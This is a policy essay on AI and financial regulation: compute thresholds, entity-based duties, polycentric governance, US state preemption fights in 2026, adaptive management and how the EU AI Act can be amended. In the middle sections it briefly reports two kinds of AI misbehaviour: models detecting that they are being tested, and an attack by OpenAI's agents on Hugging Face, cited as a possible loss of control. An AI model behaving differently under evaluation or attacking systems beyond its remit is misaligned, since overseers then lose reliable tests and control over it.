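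That second explanation points to the main objection to simple rules. Under a leverage ratio, a bank can replace government bonds with risky loans and earn more without raising more capital. The first Basel rules had a similar weakness. According to an account published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), banks could shift into assets with lower risk weights, and the later rules were partly a response to this. A ratio that predicted failure when few banks had to meet it may become less useful once all of them do, as Goodhart's law suggests.

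Haldane and Madouros recognised this danger and proposed giving both ratios equal importance, so that a bank could not satisfy one by exploiting its weaknesses. This seems sensible, since the test on large banks covers only one crisis and cannot show how they would have behaved under a strict leverage limit. Capital absorbs losses whatever causes them, so Ashby's law of requisite variety does not require a separate rule for every kind of loss. But a simple rule still has to be strict enough. Haldane and Madouros estimated that the largest banks would have needed a leverage ratio above 7 per cent to guard against failure in the crisis, while the new international minimum was 3 per cent.

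### A single number for AI

Lawmakers have also chosen a simple measure for AI, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce those risks, though it can argue that its model is an exception. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the threshold at 10²⁶, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

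A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts. For most language models, it is roughly six times the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens, the short pieces of text from which the model learns. Meta's Llama 3.1, for example, has 405 billion weights and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This is above the European threshold but below the American one.

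In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended regulatory thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train an AI model. More computation usually produces a more capable model, and it is easier to measure than capability itself. It is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. They recommended using the thresholds only to decide which models deserve closer attention, because regulators cannot tell from computation what a particular model can do.

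A fixed threshold also becomes less reliable as developers find more efficient methods. If the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that first cost C operations will cost this much after t years:

C / gᵗ

If efficiency tripled each year, a capability that required 10²⁶ operations would require 10²⁶/27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, three years later. A new model with that capability would then fall below both thresholds.

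The rate of improvement is uncertain. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which would halve the computation needed every six months. The table applies these rates to a capability that first required 10²⁶ operations.

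| Computation needed halves every | Improvement per year | Operations needed after three years | Time until it costs less than 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 times | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 years |
| 6 months | 4 times | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 years |
| 5 months | 5.3 times | 6.8 × 10²³ | 1.4 years |

There may be no single rate of algorithmic progress. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that many past gains depended on the scale of training, and that small models had improved much more slowly than earlier estimates implied. But some models have achieved a lot with relatively little computation. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. DeepSeek reported results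 similar to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that the original GPT-4, a weaker model from 2023, took about six times as much computation as V3.

Whether this matters depends on the kind of danger. If a model is risky because it can do things no earlier model could, a threshold that catches the largest new models may be adequate, and lawmakers might even raise it as those models grow. If a certain level of skill in designing pathogens is dangerous in itself, the threshold should fall as models need less computation to reach that level, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long. Sara Hooker also points out in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that models can perform better when they use more computation to answer a question, which a threshold based on training does not count.

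### Duties attached to the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed applying the main duties to companies that spend very large amounts on AI research and development, perhaps $1 billion a year, rather than to particular models. A company could not avoid these duties by training a model just below a threshold. The rules could also cover how a company protects its secrets and uses unreleased models internally.

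A spending threshold could miss a smaller company that builds a dangerous model cheaply or copies the methods of a larger one. Regulators would also have to prevent companies from avoiding the threshold by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. SB 53 combines a threshold for company size with one for training compute. Its heaviest duties apply only to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. But revenue can be a poor guide to what a research company can build. Safe Superintelligence, an American company founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product.

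Lawmakers can also attach duties to a risky activity. Congress may do this with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that its Democratic sponsor was rewriting in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new version would require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Lawmakers can also base duties on what a model can do in tests. This is closer to the danger itself, but tests are expensive, nobody can run them before a model exists, and models can sometimes detect that they are being tested.

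Computation is therefore more useful for deciding where to look first than for deciding which models are safe. The AI Act partly allows for this. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can apply the extra duties to a model below 10²⁵ operations based on other evidence, such as its test results or the number of businesses using it. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to such models. But a developer below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission that its model may qualify, so someone else has to notice the danger first.

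## Does it help to divide authority among many bodies?

A regulator may miss a danger that falls just below a threshold or outside its remit. One remedy is polycentric governance, which divides authority among several independent bodies. The idea came from research on American city services, and scholars later applied it to fisheries, irrigation and the climate. American states are now trying it on AI, while politicians in Washington argue over how much authority the states should keep.

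### Many governments in one city

In the 1950s, reformers complained that American cities had too many governments. One urban area might contain dozens of municipalities, school districts and water boards, and the reformers wanted to merge them. Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren disagreed in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (1961). They pointed out that services need to cover areas of different sizes. A playground serves a few streets, but smog can spread over a whole region, so no single boundary suits both.

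A government can pay for a service without producing it. When Lakewood, near Los Angeles, became a city in 1954, it bought policing and most other services from Los Angeles County instead of setting up its own departments. Lakewood decided how much policing it wanted, and the county supplied officers and equipment that a small city would have struggled to afford.

Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren called an area with many governments polycentric. They thought these governments formed a working system only to the extent that they competed, made contracts, cooperated or took their disputes to a central body such as a court. Without those dealings, the area would be fragmented.

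### Why several authorities might do better than one

Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics for her research on common resources, summarised the advantages of having many authorities in *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010). People close to a problem can fit rules to conditions that a distant office would not know about. Different places can also try different rules at the same time. If each place has a 20 per cent chance of finding a rule that works well, ten independent attempts have an 89 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89). Other places benefit only if someone measures the results and if they are willing to copy the better rule.

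People who live under a rule can also watch whether their neighbours follow it. They have a reason to watch if a cheat takes something from them, and they are more willing to comply when they believe that others are complying. Ostrom still expected larger bodies to deal with people who refuse to contribute, restrain local tyrants and pay for scientific research.

Dividing authority can help because one agency may act when another fails. If three agencies each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a hazard, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is under 3 per cent. But Volkswagen's software deceived both the federal agency and California's regulator because both relied on laboratory tests, and a third agency using the same test would have been deceived too.

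### Fishing places at Alanya

Elinor Ostrom's book *Governing the Commons* (1990) dealt with resources such as fish stocks and irrigation water, where it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes leaves less for everyone else. The ecologist Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that users would ruin such a resource unless someone owned it or a government controlled it. Ostrom replied that Hardin had described a resource open to anybody, whereas many communities had restricted who could use such resources and enforced their own rules, sometimes for centuries.

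One of her cases was Alanya, on Turkey's south coast, where about 100 fishers worked from small boats. In the early 1970s they fought, sometimes violently, over the best places to set their nets. Members of the local cooperative spent about ten years working out a remedy. Each September the fishers listed everyone entitled to fish and every usable site, with the sites far enough apart that one net would not block the fish from reaching the next. They drew lots for starting places. Each boat then moved one site east every day from September to January, and one site west every day from January to May, so all of them had a fair chance at the migrating fish.

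Enforcement took little effort. A fisher whose turn it was at a good site would go there early and find any intruder. The fishers settled most disputes in the coffee house and gave copies of the list to the mayor and the police. A ministry in Ankara could have ordered them to take turns but would not have known where the sites were. Ostrom still considered the arrangement fragile because it did not limit how many licensed fishers could join.

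By comparing communities that had kept their resources in good condition with others that had failed, Ostrom identified eight principles that the lasting arrangements tended to share. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, sets them out in more technical language:

- Everyone knows where the resource ends and who may use it.
- The rules suit local conditions, and what people may take is in line with what they contribute.
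- Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
- The people who monitor the resource and its users are users themselves or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and increase for more serious offences.
- People can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and close to home.
- Outside governments accept the users' right to organise.
- In a large system, local bodies work within larger ones, and each level handles what suits it.

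Garrido-Merchán applies the principles to shared AI resources, such as pooled data and publicly funded computers. They fit these resources better than they fit the dangers of advanced AI. Members of a cooperative can see who is using too much of its computer time, but the victims of an AI cyberattack usually don't belong to any community that could set rules for the developer. And once anyone can download a model's weights, nobody can control who uses the model.

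### Evidence from police forces and shared resources

In 1970 Elinor Ostrom and her students studied three small towns next to Indianapolis that each had their own police. They compared the towns with similar neighbourhoods that the much larger city force patrolled. Residents of the towns were less likely to have been victims of crime, reported faster responses and rated their police more highly. Near Chicago, the researchers found that two poor, mostly black villages had policing about as good as similar neighbourhoods in the city, although Chicago spent roughly 14 times as much on the city neighbourhoods.

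The research then expanded to 80 metropolitan areas. Many police forces operated in these areas, but two forces rarely provided the same service to the same people. With the same resources, the most efficient forces in areas with many forces produced more than the most efficient forces in areas with few. Ostrom reports that the team never found a large force that provided direct services to residents, such as patrols, better than smaller ones in the same area. Small forces often relied on larger organisations for other work, such as laboratory tests.

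These comparisons are good evidence against the reformers' assumption that merging police forces would improve them. But the researchers could not assign residents to police forces at random, and people who chose to live in a small town may have differed from their neighbours in the city. The findings on patrols are also weak evidence about crimes that cross town boundaries, where a small force would be more disadvantaged.

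Michael Cox, Gwen Arnold and Sergio Villamayor-Tomás reviewed 91 studies of the eight principles in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (2010) and concluded that the evidence supported the principles well. They recommended splitting three of the principles in two, for example to separate the boundary around the users from the boundary around the resource. Jacopo Baggio and colleagues (2016) coded 69 cases and found that the importance of some principles depended on the resource. Clear limits on membership mattered more for fish that move around, and monitoring mattered more for forests and irrigation water. For all these resources, it was important that rules suited local conditions and that what people took was fair relative to what they contributed.

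Most of this evidence comes from case studies, so cause and effect are hard to separate. A community whose members already trust one another may find it easier both to agree on rules and to protect its fish. The studies also do not compare each community's results with what a competent central agency would have achieved there.

### Costs, gaps and unequal power

Every additional authority needs staff, and a company may have to report the same facts to several authorities in different formats. Responsibility can also become unclear. In 2014 Flint, Michigan, then run by a state-appointed manager, began drawing its water from a local river without the treatment that stops lead from dissolving out of old pipes. City, state and federal officials all had some authority over the water. The inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency later found that the agency had enough information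 and legal power to issue an emergency order in June 2015. Federal authority should have served as a backup, but the agency did not issue the order until January 2016 because its regional office had thought that the state's actions prevented it from doing so.

Tiffany Morrison and colleagues argued in *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* (2019) that researchers had paid too little attention to power. Some bodies have power because they write the formal rules, and others because they interpret those rules from day to day or influence what people see as the problem. A diagram with many independent centres can therefore hide that one of them usually gets its way. In an earlier study of the Great Barrier Reef, Morrison (2017) found that the number and variety of bodies protecting it had grown over several decades and remained fairly stable, even as political and economic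 changes made the arrangement less effective.

Free riding is a more basic difficulty. Suppose each of ten cities could spend $10 million on cutting its emissions, and each cut would be worth $2 million to every one of the ten. Together they would gain $20 million from each cut, but the city that paid for it would get back only $2 million, so it would be better off leaving the job to others. Ostrom answered that many cuts also have local benefits. If the same measure also saved the city $9 million in fuel bills and health costs, the city would get back $11 million, so the cut would be worth making even if no other city made one.

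### Climate action without a treaty

Ostrom used this argument to encourage cities, states and regions to cut emissions without waiting for an enforceable global treaty. By 2010, 1,026 American mayors had pledged to cut their cities' emissions, and ten north-eastern states had set up a carbon market for power stations. She acknowledged that these efforts had not yet greatly reduced global emissions. Some of her evidence for their effects was also weak. For example, she credited the European Union's carbon market with a substantial reduction, citing a 2 per cent fall in carbon dioxide emissions between 1990 and 2005, but the market only opened in 2005.

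Later evidence is firmer. Patrick Bayer and Michaël Aklin (2020) estimated that the European market reduced emissions by more than a billion tonnes between 2008 and 2016, or about 3.8 per cent of the EU's total. This is only partly a success for divided authority, since the market placed a common cap on thousands of industrial plants in many countries. The smaller American scheme had a problem Ostrom had anticipated. Harrison Fell and Peter Maniloff (2018) found that it reduced coal-fired generation in the member states, while gas-fired power stations in nearby states produced more electricity to compensate.

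A central treaty does not remove such problems. The Kyoto Protocol let companies in developing countries earn credits by reducing emissions. Almost 30 per cent of the credits came from destroying one gas, a by-product of making refrigerants. According to research that Ostrom cites, a factory could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from the refrigerants. Some factories appear to have produced the gas mainly to be paid for destroying it. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than a tenth since 2010. They might have risen further without local action, but it has clearly not been enough.

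### International rules with no agreed ranking

Scholars of international relations have a separate term, "regime complex", for a set of overlapping institutions that make rules on the same subject, with none ranked above the others. Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced it in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (2004). In that case, trade agreements encouraged countries to protect inventions based on plants, a treaty on biodiversity recognised each country's sovereignty over its own plants, and a treaty on seeds gave breeders easier access to important crops. A government that disliked the rules in one forum could press for different ones in another, and countries often had to work out the resulting contradictions when they applied the rules at home.

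Robert Keohane and Victor argued in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (2011) that this arrangement had some advantages over a single climate treaty. Governments could make progress on forests or one industrial gas without agreeing on everything else, and could change one agreement without reopening the others. Keohane and Victor also warned that a regime complex could become incoherent or let countries avoid their obligations. They proposed judging it by standards such as accountability and fairness, instead of assuming that variety was good in itself.

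Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, applied the idea to AI in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025). Companies, standards bodies, regional organisations and groups of rich countries have written AI principles or rules, and Maas considers how such a scattered arrangement might still become coherent and effective. Reviewing the book in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), Chesterman accepts that the arrangement allows experiments and lets institutions learn from one another. But he objects that Maas often writes about what "we" should do without explaining why the governments and companies that hold power would do it.

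Participation is also very uneven. Chesterman cites a 2024 United Nations estimate that only seven countries had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while about a hundred had joined none. Those seven were the members of the G7 group of rich democracies. Developing countries could influence the rules on plants partly because they had plants that others wanted. Most countries have no comparable influence over the few companies that build the leading AI models.

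### American states and the White House

Authority is divided more definitely in the United States, where states can pass their own AI laws and federal law can override them (preemption). Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) of 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA represents technology companies and wants a single national standard, so large numbers help its case. The National Conference of State Legislatures, which represents the lawmakers who write such bills, counted about 100 measures adopted in 38 states that year.

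Both figures overstate how many rules apply to the most advanced models, because many state measures concern other subjects, such as faked images or the government's own use of AI. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) names only three states with laws on the safety of frontier models: California, New York and Illinois.

The industry's complaint is more justified for other kinds of AI law. At a debate on 1 December 2026, Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect to do it. He also warned that small businesses would suffer most from inconsistent rules (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This matters less for California's frontier law, which places its heaviest duties on large companies.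 A better argument for a national rule is that California's law affects people across the country who cannot vote in California.

President Trump and his allies in Congress have tried several ways to restrict state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on such laws from a budget bill. In December Trump signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order told the attorney general to set up a team solely to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, maintains that the president cannot cancel a state law himself. An executive order can direct federal agencies and lawyers, but overriding state law normally requires a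 federal statute or a regulation that Congress has authorised. By the end of November 2026 neither the order nor a related proposal from the Federal Trade Commission had produced a court ruling, but Colorado had weakened its AI law while facing lawsuits from the Justice Department and the AI company xAI.

The White House also used informal pressure. In Utah, Republican lawmaker Doug Fiefia proposed HB 286, which would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a state House committee without opposition. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill died in the Senate, while Keith says Fiefia withdrew it. The White House had no formal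 role in Utah's decision, so this looks like the kind of unequal power that Morrison and colleagues describe, though the bill might have failed without the letter. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, and he plans to bring the bill back.

### A federal ceiling or a federal floor

Congress can override state laws in two main ways. A federal ceiling stops states from setting stricter rules than the national one, while a federal floor overrides only weaker state laws. If a federal law gave developers 15 days to report a safety incident and a state law gave them three, a ceiling would override the state's deadline, but a floor would leave it in place. Members of Congress moved from one approach towards the other during 2026.

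| Date | Proposal | What states would lose | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Draft of the Great American AI Act | Laws specifically on how developers build models, for three years | Split into separate bills |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | The power to add new duties for developers on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | Awaiting a rewrite |
| November 2026 | Outline of a revised FRONTIER Act | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Full text not published |
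| November 2026 | Outline of the SAFE AI Act | No stronger protections, since the federal law would be a floor | Bill not yet introduced |

The June draft, by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have created the first comprehensive federal rules for frontier developers. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it displaced so many state laws. Also in June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. Fiefia said at the December debate that three years is a lifetime in AI.

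The draft kept one advantage of divided authority. State attorneys general could have received companies' confidential reports and enforced the federal rules alongside the federal government. In a paper on the draft, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) explained that this would prevent the federal government from being "a single point of failure". If a federal agency neglected enforcement, the states could still act. But they would all enforce the same rules, so any gap in those rules would exist in every state, and no state could try different ones.

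The *FRONTIER Act*, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, has gaps of this kind. It would require a large developer to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A company counts as large only if, over the previous three years, it has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI and had revenue above $50 million. A research company without sales, such as Safe Superintelligence in early 2025, would not count. Officials could raise the bill's thresholds, including the one for training computation, but could not lower them as training became more efficient. If the federal law were only a floor, a state could cover the companies it missed.

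On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would turn the FRONTIER Act into a floor, a minimum standard that states could exceed. Two Democrats and a Utah Republican released their outline for the SAFE AI Act the same day. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, describes that act as "a floor – not a ceiling". A floor can be hard to apply. If a state law requires faster reports than the federal law but covers fewer kinds of incident, it is not obvious which law protects people more. Unless Congress explains how to compare them, courts will probably have to decide, and companies may not know for years which rules they have to follow.

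The November midterm elections made a federal floor more likely, but it is still unlikely to pass soon. According to Lau and colleagues, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a presidential veto, so a new law will require Republican support. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the old Congress ends in January 2027, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. At the December debate, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, the head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, expected a comprehensive law within a year. States may act sooner, because Democrats also took full control of six more state governments.

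### Copying a law and learning from it

Fiefia called the states "laboratories of democracy", a phrase that goes back to a 1932 Supreme Court opinion by Louis Brandeis. States have sometimes behaved like laboratories. Craig Volden (2006) found that, in running a children's health insurance programme, they tended to copy states that had succeeded in insuring more poor children, which they could do because everyone could see how many children had insurance.

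State lawmakers have read one another's AI bills. Fiefia's bill used the same computation and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53 and the same 15-day deadline for reporting an incident, but added a duty to publish plans for protecting children who use chatbots. New York also adopted the computation threshold but shortened the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The ideas also spread to Washington, D.C. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, cites lawyers who think the June draft drew on the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

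The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, would correct an apparent weakness in California's law, which mostly covers incidents that have already caused harm. Developers would have to report the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control over a model even if nobody had been hurt. An attack like the one by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face might count as a loss of control, although the bill does not define that term.

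But these lawmakers were copying and improving the wording of one another's laws without knowing how well any of them worked. SB 53 had been in force for about six weeks when the White House objected to Utah's bill, and New York's law does not take effect until January 2027, so the states have hardly begun to learn from the results. Copying also makes the states less useful as backups for one another, because if ten of them define a large developer in the same way, all ten will overlook any company that the definition misses.

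The evidence should improve. From 2027 California must publish a yearly summary of the incidents that developers report, and New York's new AI office will also report annually. Researchers could then compare what officials learn under a 72-hour deadline and a 15-day one, although companies that operate in both states may meet the stricter deadline everywhere. If Congress replaced both laws with a single rule before then, the comparison would be impossible.

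## Can rules be written to change with the evidence?

Even if American states learn how well their AI laws work, somebody still has to revise them, and few legislatures plan for that. In *Governing complexity*, Cosens, Ruhl and colleagues (2021) observe that legal systems exist partly to keep conditions stable, because businesses and other organisations do better when they know what to expect. Ecologists and political scientists have proposed ways to build revision into a rule from the start, and the EU has tried something similar with its AI Act.

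### Treating a policy as an experiment

C. S. Holling, who later wrote about the pathology of command and control, set out adaptive management in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978). Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist, developed its mathematics in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources* (1986). Under this approach, managers first write down competing explanations of how a system works, often as computer models. They choose an action that should do reasonably well under any of the explanations and also help tell them apart. They then measure the result, give more weight to the explanation that predicted it best, and choose the next action accordingly. Gunderson and Norberg stress in *The adaptive process* that the models are meant to clarify aims and eliminate weak explanations, not to forecast a policy's effects.

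The US Fish and Wildlife Service has used this cycle to set duck-hunting rules since 1995. It began with four models of the mallard population, which differed over whether hunting adds to natural deaths or mostly replaces them, and over how much crowding reduces breeding. Surveyors count the ducks every spring. If a model had weight w before the count, and gave probability L to the number that surveyors found, its new weight is:

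wL / (the sum of wL over all the models)

If two models start with equal weight and the count was three times as likely under the first as under the second, the first model's weight rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

A small trial can be worth far more than the catch lost in running it. Suppose ten similar bays each yield 100 tonnes of fish a year. According to one model, closing a bay for two years would raise its catch to 130 tonnes a year for the next 20 years. According to another, closing it would achieve nothing. If the models are equally likely, closing every bay at once loses 2,000 tonnes and brings an expected gain of 3,000, for a net gain of 1,000. If managers close one bay first, they lose only 200 tonnes when the closure fails. When it succeeds, they can close the other nine, for a net gain of 4,000 tonnes across all ten. The expected net gain is then 1,900 tonnes. This assumes that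 a trial in one bay shows which model is right and that little catch is lost by waiting. It also requires several similar sites, which managers of a single large river do not have.

### Artificial floods in the Grand Canyon

Glen Canyon Dam in Arizona has controlled the Colorado River above the Grand Canyon since 1963. Spring floods used to pile sand along the banks, forming beaches where rafters camp and backwaters where young fish shelter. The dam holds back about 95 per cent of the sand that once reached the upper end of the national park, and its operators vary the flow to meet demand for electricity. In 1992, as the beaches shrank, Congress told the Interior Department to run the dam in a way that protected the canyon and to monitor the results. The department set up a committee of government agencies, tribes, electricity buyers, environmental groups and others to advise it.

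Scientists first assumed that sand from tributaries would settle on the riverbed for several years, so that an occasional flood could lift it onto the banks. In spring 1996, dam operators tested this by releasing about 1,270 cubic metres of water a second for seven days, roughly half the flow of a typical spring flood before the dam was built. The beaches grew, but measurements showed that much of the new sand had come from the underwater parts of older sandbars. Normal dam releases had been washing the tributaries' sand downstream within months. Most of the beach growth happened in the first few days.

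Operators therefore timed the second flood, in November 2004, to follow storms that had brought sand down the Paria River, a tributary just below the dam. They released a slightly smaller flow for only 60 hours, which used about a third as much water. Sandbars grew more in the upper canyon, where the fresh sand was, than farther down. A third flood, in March 2008, had more sand available and built bars more widely, though many eroded within six months. It also unintentionally helped young rainbow trout survive unusually well. Trout eat and compete with the humpback chub, a protected native fish.

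In 2012 the Interior Department turned these lessons into a standing procedure. Scientists measure the sand the Paria delivers and use a computer model to calculate the largest flood that would still leave the canyon with more sand than before. Operators can then release that flood in spring or autumn without a separate environmental review each time. They had done so five times by 2018, and photographs showed that more than half of the monitored sandbars grew after each of the first three floods.

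This procedure took 16 years to develop after the first flood, and it did not settle every dispute. In 2021 officials decided against a flood, despite plentiful sand, because the reservoir was very low. Floods also reduce electricity generation when water bypasses the turbines. The experiments could show when to release a flood, but people still had to decide how much electricity to give up to maintain a beach.

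### Why managers rarely finish the cycle

Walters reviewed more than 100 attempts at adaptive management in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (2007). In most, managers never carried out an experiment, and the few experiments that went ahead had serious monitoring problems. He blamed a lack of money for measurement, decision-makers who would not admit uncertainty, and a shortage of people willing to do the hard work of organising a trial.

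Martin Westgate, Gene Likens and David Lindenmayer found a similar pattern in *Adaptive management of biological systems* (2013). Of the 1,336 articles they identified, only 61 claimed to put adaptive management into practice. These covered 54 projects, 13 of which had published monitoring data. Agencies don't always publish their results in journals, so the true number is probably higher, but unpublished results are less useful to others.

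American courts have made it harder for agencies to leave their future actions undecided. In 2007 a federal judge rejected a plan to protect the delta smelt, a small Californian fish. The plan required officials to meet and consider action if the fish declined, but did not commit them to act. The judge had good reason to object, since an agency can call almost any delay "adaptive". But a plan that fixes every response in advance leaves little room to use what managers learn. The Glen Canyon procedure handles both problems fairly well by fixing the measurement and the calculation while letting the size of the flood vary.

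The people a policy affects often want certainty too. A farmer who has planted crops would rather know how much irrigation water to expect than take part in an experiment to find out how much can safely be taken from the river.

Revision is also rare outside conservation. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen found only a few American environmental, health and safety programmes with plans both to revisit their rules and to produce new evidence for doing so. One of the best examples was air quality, where the law requires the EPA to review its main limits every five years. After the agency first limited the finest airborne particles in 1997, industry attacked the two main health studies behind the rule. The Health Effects Institute, which is funded by the EPA and carmakers, had other researchers reanalyse the data, and in 2000 they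 confirmed the main findings.

The EPA has often missed the five-year deadline, but it cut the annual limit from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024. A schedule can make officials review the evidence, but it cannot guarantee that their successors will act on it. In 2025, under President Trump, the EPA asked a court to cancel the 2024 cut.

### Using what is known and finding out more

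An agency that enforces a rule well may be bad at discovering that the rule no longer works. Andreas Duit and Victor Galaz (2008) distinguished four types of governance by their capacity for *exploitation*, which means putting known solutions into effect, and *exploration*, which means finding new ones. Gunderson and Norberg explain that exploitation depends on whatever makes people cooperate, such as enforcement, trust and shared norms. Exploration depends on independent universities, open public debate and enough money to try things that may fail.

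| Type of governance | Exploitation | Exploration |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | Strong | Weak |
| Flexible | Weak | Strong |
| Fragile | Weak | Weak |
| Robust | Strong | Strong |

Duit and Galaz expect rigid governance to cope well with gradual change, because established methods need only small adjustments. It is more likely to fail after a sudden shift, such as the collapse of a fish stock, when those methods stop working. Under flexible governance, authorities may notice the shift and find a response but be unable to get everyone to carry it out. Fragile governance may struggle even with gradual change. Robust governance has the best chance in all these situations, but a cascade of failures could overwhelm even this type, because it crosses the boundaries between authorities and leaves little time to experiment or negotiate.

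*Governance and complexity*, a summary from the Stockholm Resilience Centre, where both researchers worked, makes clear that these are hypotheses about how each type would perform. They are also difficult to test, because researchers may call a system robust on the grounds that it survived a crisis, and its survival then cannot count as evidence that robust systems do better.

### Central goals and local methods

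Experimentalist governance relies on differences that arise when many bodies pursue the same goal in their own ways, whereas adaptive management usually needs scientists to design an experiment. Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin described it in *Learning from Difference* (2008), drawing mainly on the European Union. Central and local bodies first agree on broad goals and ways to measure progress. The local bodies, which can be national agencies or companies, then choose their own methods. In return, they must report their results and have them compared with those of others. Everyone then uses the comparisons to revise the goals, measures and procedures, and the process repeats.

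Participants may not want to report poor results or adopt a competitor's methods. Sabel and Zeitlin propose a "penalty default", an outcome so unattractive that the parties would rather cooperate than accept it. The central authority doesn't have to know the best solution, only what the parties want to avoid. Sabel and David Victor extended the argument to climate policy in *Fixing the Climate* (2022), with the Montreal Protocol as one of their models. They argued that countries could not negotiate a detailed global bargain before industries had discovered which clean technologies worked.

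Tuna fishing in the eastern Pacific is a good example. Yellowfin tuna there often swim beneath dolphins, and crews surrounded both with the same nets. The nets killed about 133,000 dolphins in 1986. The United States then banned tuna imports from countries whose fleets killed too many. In 1992 the fishing countries agreed to an annual limit on dolphin deaths that would fall over time. Each boat received an equal share of the limit, and every large boat carried an observer. A crew that used up its share had to stop setting nets around dolphins for the rest of the year.

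An international panel reviewed the observers' reports, and captains with poor records were trained in methods other captains used to release dolphins from the net. Dolphin deaths fell from about 15,500 in 1992 to 3,600 in 1993, and to below 2,000 by the end of the decade. In *Global Experimentalist Governance* (2014), Gráinne de Búrca, Robert Keohane and Sabel treated this as a case of successful experimentalism, with the American import ban as the penalty default. But annual deaths had already fallen by about 80 per cent between 1986 and 1991, so the agreement was not the only cause of the decline.

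The political scientist Tanja Börzel argued in *Experimentalist governance in the EU* (2012) that supporters had underestimated the role of central power. She thought negotiation in the EU usually works because the participants know that a higher authority could otherwise impose a decision. The tuna case supports her argument, since the United States had a large market and was willing to close it. An authority without a credible threat may still receive reports, but it has little power over participants who ignore their findings.

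### Which parts of the AI Act can change

The EU's AI Act combines duties written into the law with details that officials and experts can revise more easily.

| Part of the Act | Who can change it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices, main duties, maximum fines and starting dates | European Parliament and national governments | A new law, which the Commission must first propose |
| High-risk uses, the compute threshold and lists of required documents | Commission | A "delegated act", which Parliament or the governments can block within three months, or six if they ask for more time |
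| Technical detail on high-risk systems | European standards bodies | A standard that the Commission requests; companies that follow it are presumed to comply |
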